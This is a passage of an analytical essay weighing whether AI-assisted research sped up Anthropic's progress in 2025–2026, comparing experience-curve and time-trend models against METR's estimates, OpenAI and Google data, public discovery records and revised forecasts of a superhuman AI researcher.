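| Experience curve | Steadily, reaching tenfold | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Experience curve | Tenfold at the start, then no more | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In the last row, progress starts at 1.9 times its old pace and then slows, as the factory's did after its one large order. An acceleration of 1.9 is therefore easy to explain if it lasts a few weeks. A year of it is hard to explain on this curve, because by the end labour would have to be about a thousand times what it would have been on its old path.

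METR's central estimate is higher than any of these averages. Its estimate of 1.4 for all developers is close to the experience curve, and its lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, matches the compromise. Unless the low estimates are right, the measured acceleration is evidence against an unchanged time trend. But it is larger than the experience curve predicts, so the return to research is well above 1, AI added far more labour than staff reported, or something else contributed.

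Random variation further weakens the comparison. With the yearly shock of 0.4 assumed earlier for AI software and ten years of past data, a one-year forecast of log efficiency has a standard deviation of about 0.42. If labour rises steadily to ten times its starting level, the experience curve predicts a 5.1-fold gain in efficiency and the time trend predicts a 3-fold gain. In logs, these forecasts differ by only 1.3 standard deviations, so one year of data would not have shown which was right, even with perfect measurements.

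### A new training method as the cause

A change in training method could produce the same break without any help from automated AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the acceleration in the best ECI scores when reasoning models arrived in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was benefiting from the same training method about a year later.

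Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in 2024, which almost exactly matches METR's 1.9-fold acceleration. Few people would credit coding agents for the 2024 acceleration, since agents were not yet good enough. The catch-up explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because a company catching up would speed up more than the industry as a whole.

The explanation that a new method caused the acceleration fits less well with METR's view that AI caused most of it by October 2026. However, METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, and a new method might have started the acceleration that AI then kept going. OpenAI's models could help decide between the two explanations. If research agents are now the main cause, OpenAI should see a second acceleration, because its researchers use agents heavily too.

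dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph under several assumptions. The scores fit quite well with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. If the new slope begins ten weeks after the first version of that model, to allow researchers time to make use of it, it is 1.69 times the old one. On dprkay's reading, progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently. This would match a steady increase in AI labour better than a single break in October 2025 does, but the error bars are too wide to choose between them.

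Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and new staff would count as effort in an experience curve in the same way as AI labour. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists this among METR's caveats, along with the possibility that developers had tuned models to the benchmarks.

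### What OpenAI and Google have measured

OpenAI has published more about its inputs than Anthropic has. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with coding speed or the number of experiments, because many things can slow research down.

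OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with data on agent use, code, experiments and an internal version of the ECI. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), Grendel1209 reads OpenAI's charts as evidence against METR's conclusion. Agent use had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, a company with models almost as good should also have clearly accelerated.

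How far this counts against METR depends on what researchers learn from. If experience in AI research is the number of experiments run, OpenAI's researchers have been gaining little experience from their agents, and an experience curve would predict little acceleration. If better judgement can replace experiments, as it partly did in Prime Intellect's small trial, the flat line is compatible with faster progress. Agents might be choosing better experiments or analysing each one more thoroughly, and the number of experiments alone cannot show whether they are. New methods may also need more than a few months to reach a finished model.

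The technology writer Ramez Naam, who has argued that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, uses company data to question the forecasts more directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google with the horizons suggested by the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates that the best models on 1 September had an ECI-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

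Some of the gap could come from tasks that no one could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail whatever the agent does, because the request is unclear or the idea cannot work. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent must complete 94% of the rest. With the success curve used earlier (s = 1), the 80% horizon becomes a quarter as long. If 19% of tasks are impossible, it becomes one-twentieth as long. A small error in the estimated share of impossible tasks can therefore account for much of a 33-fold gap.

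Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have under either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of rapid takeoff. This slow growth is harder to attribute to impossible tasks, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. If the slow growth continues, the acceleration METR measured may be mostly confined to tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. METR itself says that its estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

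Neither company's data can show what happened at Anthropic, which Naam criticises for publishing nothing comparable. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful. The full title of METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The public record of discoveries

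If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries outside the companies should be arriving faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checks this by looking for a change of slope around January 2026 in public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms.

The discovery of software vulnerabilities accelerated most clearly. Developers of the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. For cURL, a program for transferring data, the count rose from 9 to 36 by late June. The number that attackers were known to have exploited grew much less, which suggests many of the additional vulnerabilities were less important, or that attackers had not yet used them. Mathematics had accelerated somewhat by then and has accelerated a great deal since, with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in November.

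The seven data series on better algorithms are the most relevant to an experience curve for AI software, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 points of playing strength a year. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. AI contributed five records to the NanoGPT speedrun, but these made up a fairly small share of the total improvement.

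One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed abruptly. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, and it had fallen only from 2.3755 to 2.3713 between 1990 and 2024. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October 2026 that lowers it to 2.25, and proved in November that no method can do better. The result is a large theoretical advance, but it doesn't show that the methods used to train AI systems are improving any faster.

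METR suggests several reasons why discovery has accelerated in some fields and not others. People have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and AI may be better at some kinds of problem. AI companies also have reason to keep efficiency gains secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with frontier AI development, so outsiders may have weaker research assistants than the company's own staff. The public record is therefore only mild evidence against an acceleration inside the companies. But if more AI labour raised efficiency everywhere by a fixed proportion, some of these series should have accelerated.

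### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even the group's most bullish member gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

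They reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
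| Use their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The first three methods are time trends fitted to a recent period, and they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The forecast of 2027 therefore depends on the new pace lasting, not on an experience curve or an intelligence explosion. If reasoning methods raised Anthropic's pace permanently, the straight-line forecast could be right even though AI researchers contributed little to the increase. If the pace rose because of a one-time increase in AI labour, the speed-up should fade.

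The full model includes the feedback from automation, but it did not predict the acceleration. In its August version, even the most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate makes the model consistent with the new evidence, but does not correct whatever caused the miss. It also treats a heavily redacted estimate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 before any allowance for AI's share, as a fairly precise observation. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later. Some move towards earlier dates is justified, but a move of several years towards 2027 looks too large for evidence of this quality.

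### Readings to watch over the next year

Another year of data should be more informative, because the predictions will differ more. In the example above, AI labour rose steadily to ten times its old path by October 2026. If it stays at ten times that path, the experience curve predicts that progress will slow from 1.4 times its old pace to about 1.1 times by October 2027. If AI labour instead rises tenfold again, to a hundred times its old path, the curve predicts that the pace will hold at about 1.4 times. If progress continues at 1.9 times the old pace in either case, a new, steeper time trend would describe it better than the experience curve.

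The table assumes that companies report research effort separately from progress. The baselines are Anthropic's recent growth of about 29 AECI points a year and the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best models overall.

| Reading by late 2027 | Favours a time trend | Favours an experience curve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI growth while AI labour keeps multiplying | Stays near 29 points a year, or falls back towards 15 | Rises further as the growth of total effort speeds up |
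| Anthropic's AECI growth if AI labour levels off | Stays near 29 points a year | Falls within months |
| OpenAI's and Google's ECI growth | No new break as agent use rises | A second break, following the growth in research effort |
| Compute needed to train a model to a fixed target | Falls at the same yearly rate | Falls faster at companies where effort grew faster |
| 80% time horizons on a fixed set of real research tasks | Keep doubling at a steady interval | Double at shorter intervals as effort grows faster |

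A single reading could still be misleading. AECI could rise faster because of another new training method, and time horizons could grow slowly because researchers give better agents harder tasks. Readings from several companies would be more convincing, particularly if the companies that added the most effort also sped up the most.

A deliberate slowdown would be an even better test, since its timing would not depend on how well research was going. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. If a company cut research effort by half for six months while keeping its training runs on schedule, the time trend would predict no change in algorithmic progress. If the return were 1 and effort had been tripling yearly, the experience curve would predict that the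 pace halves at once and then partly recovers.
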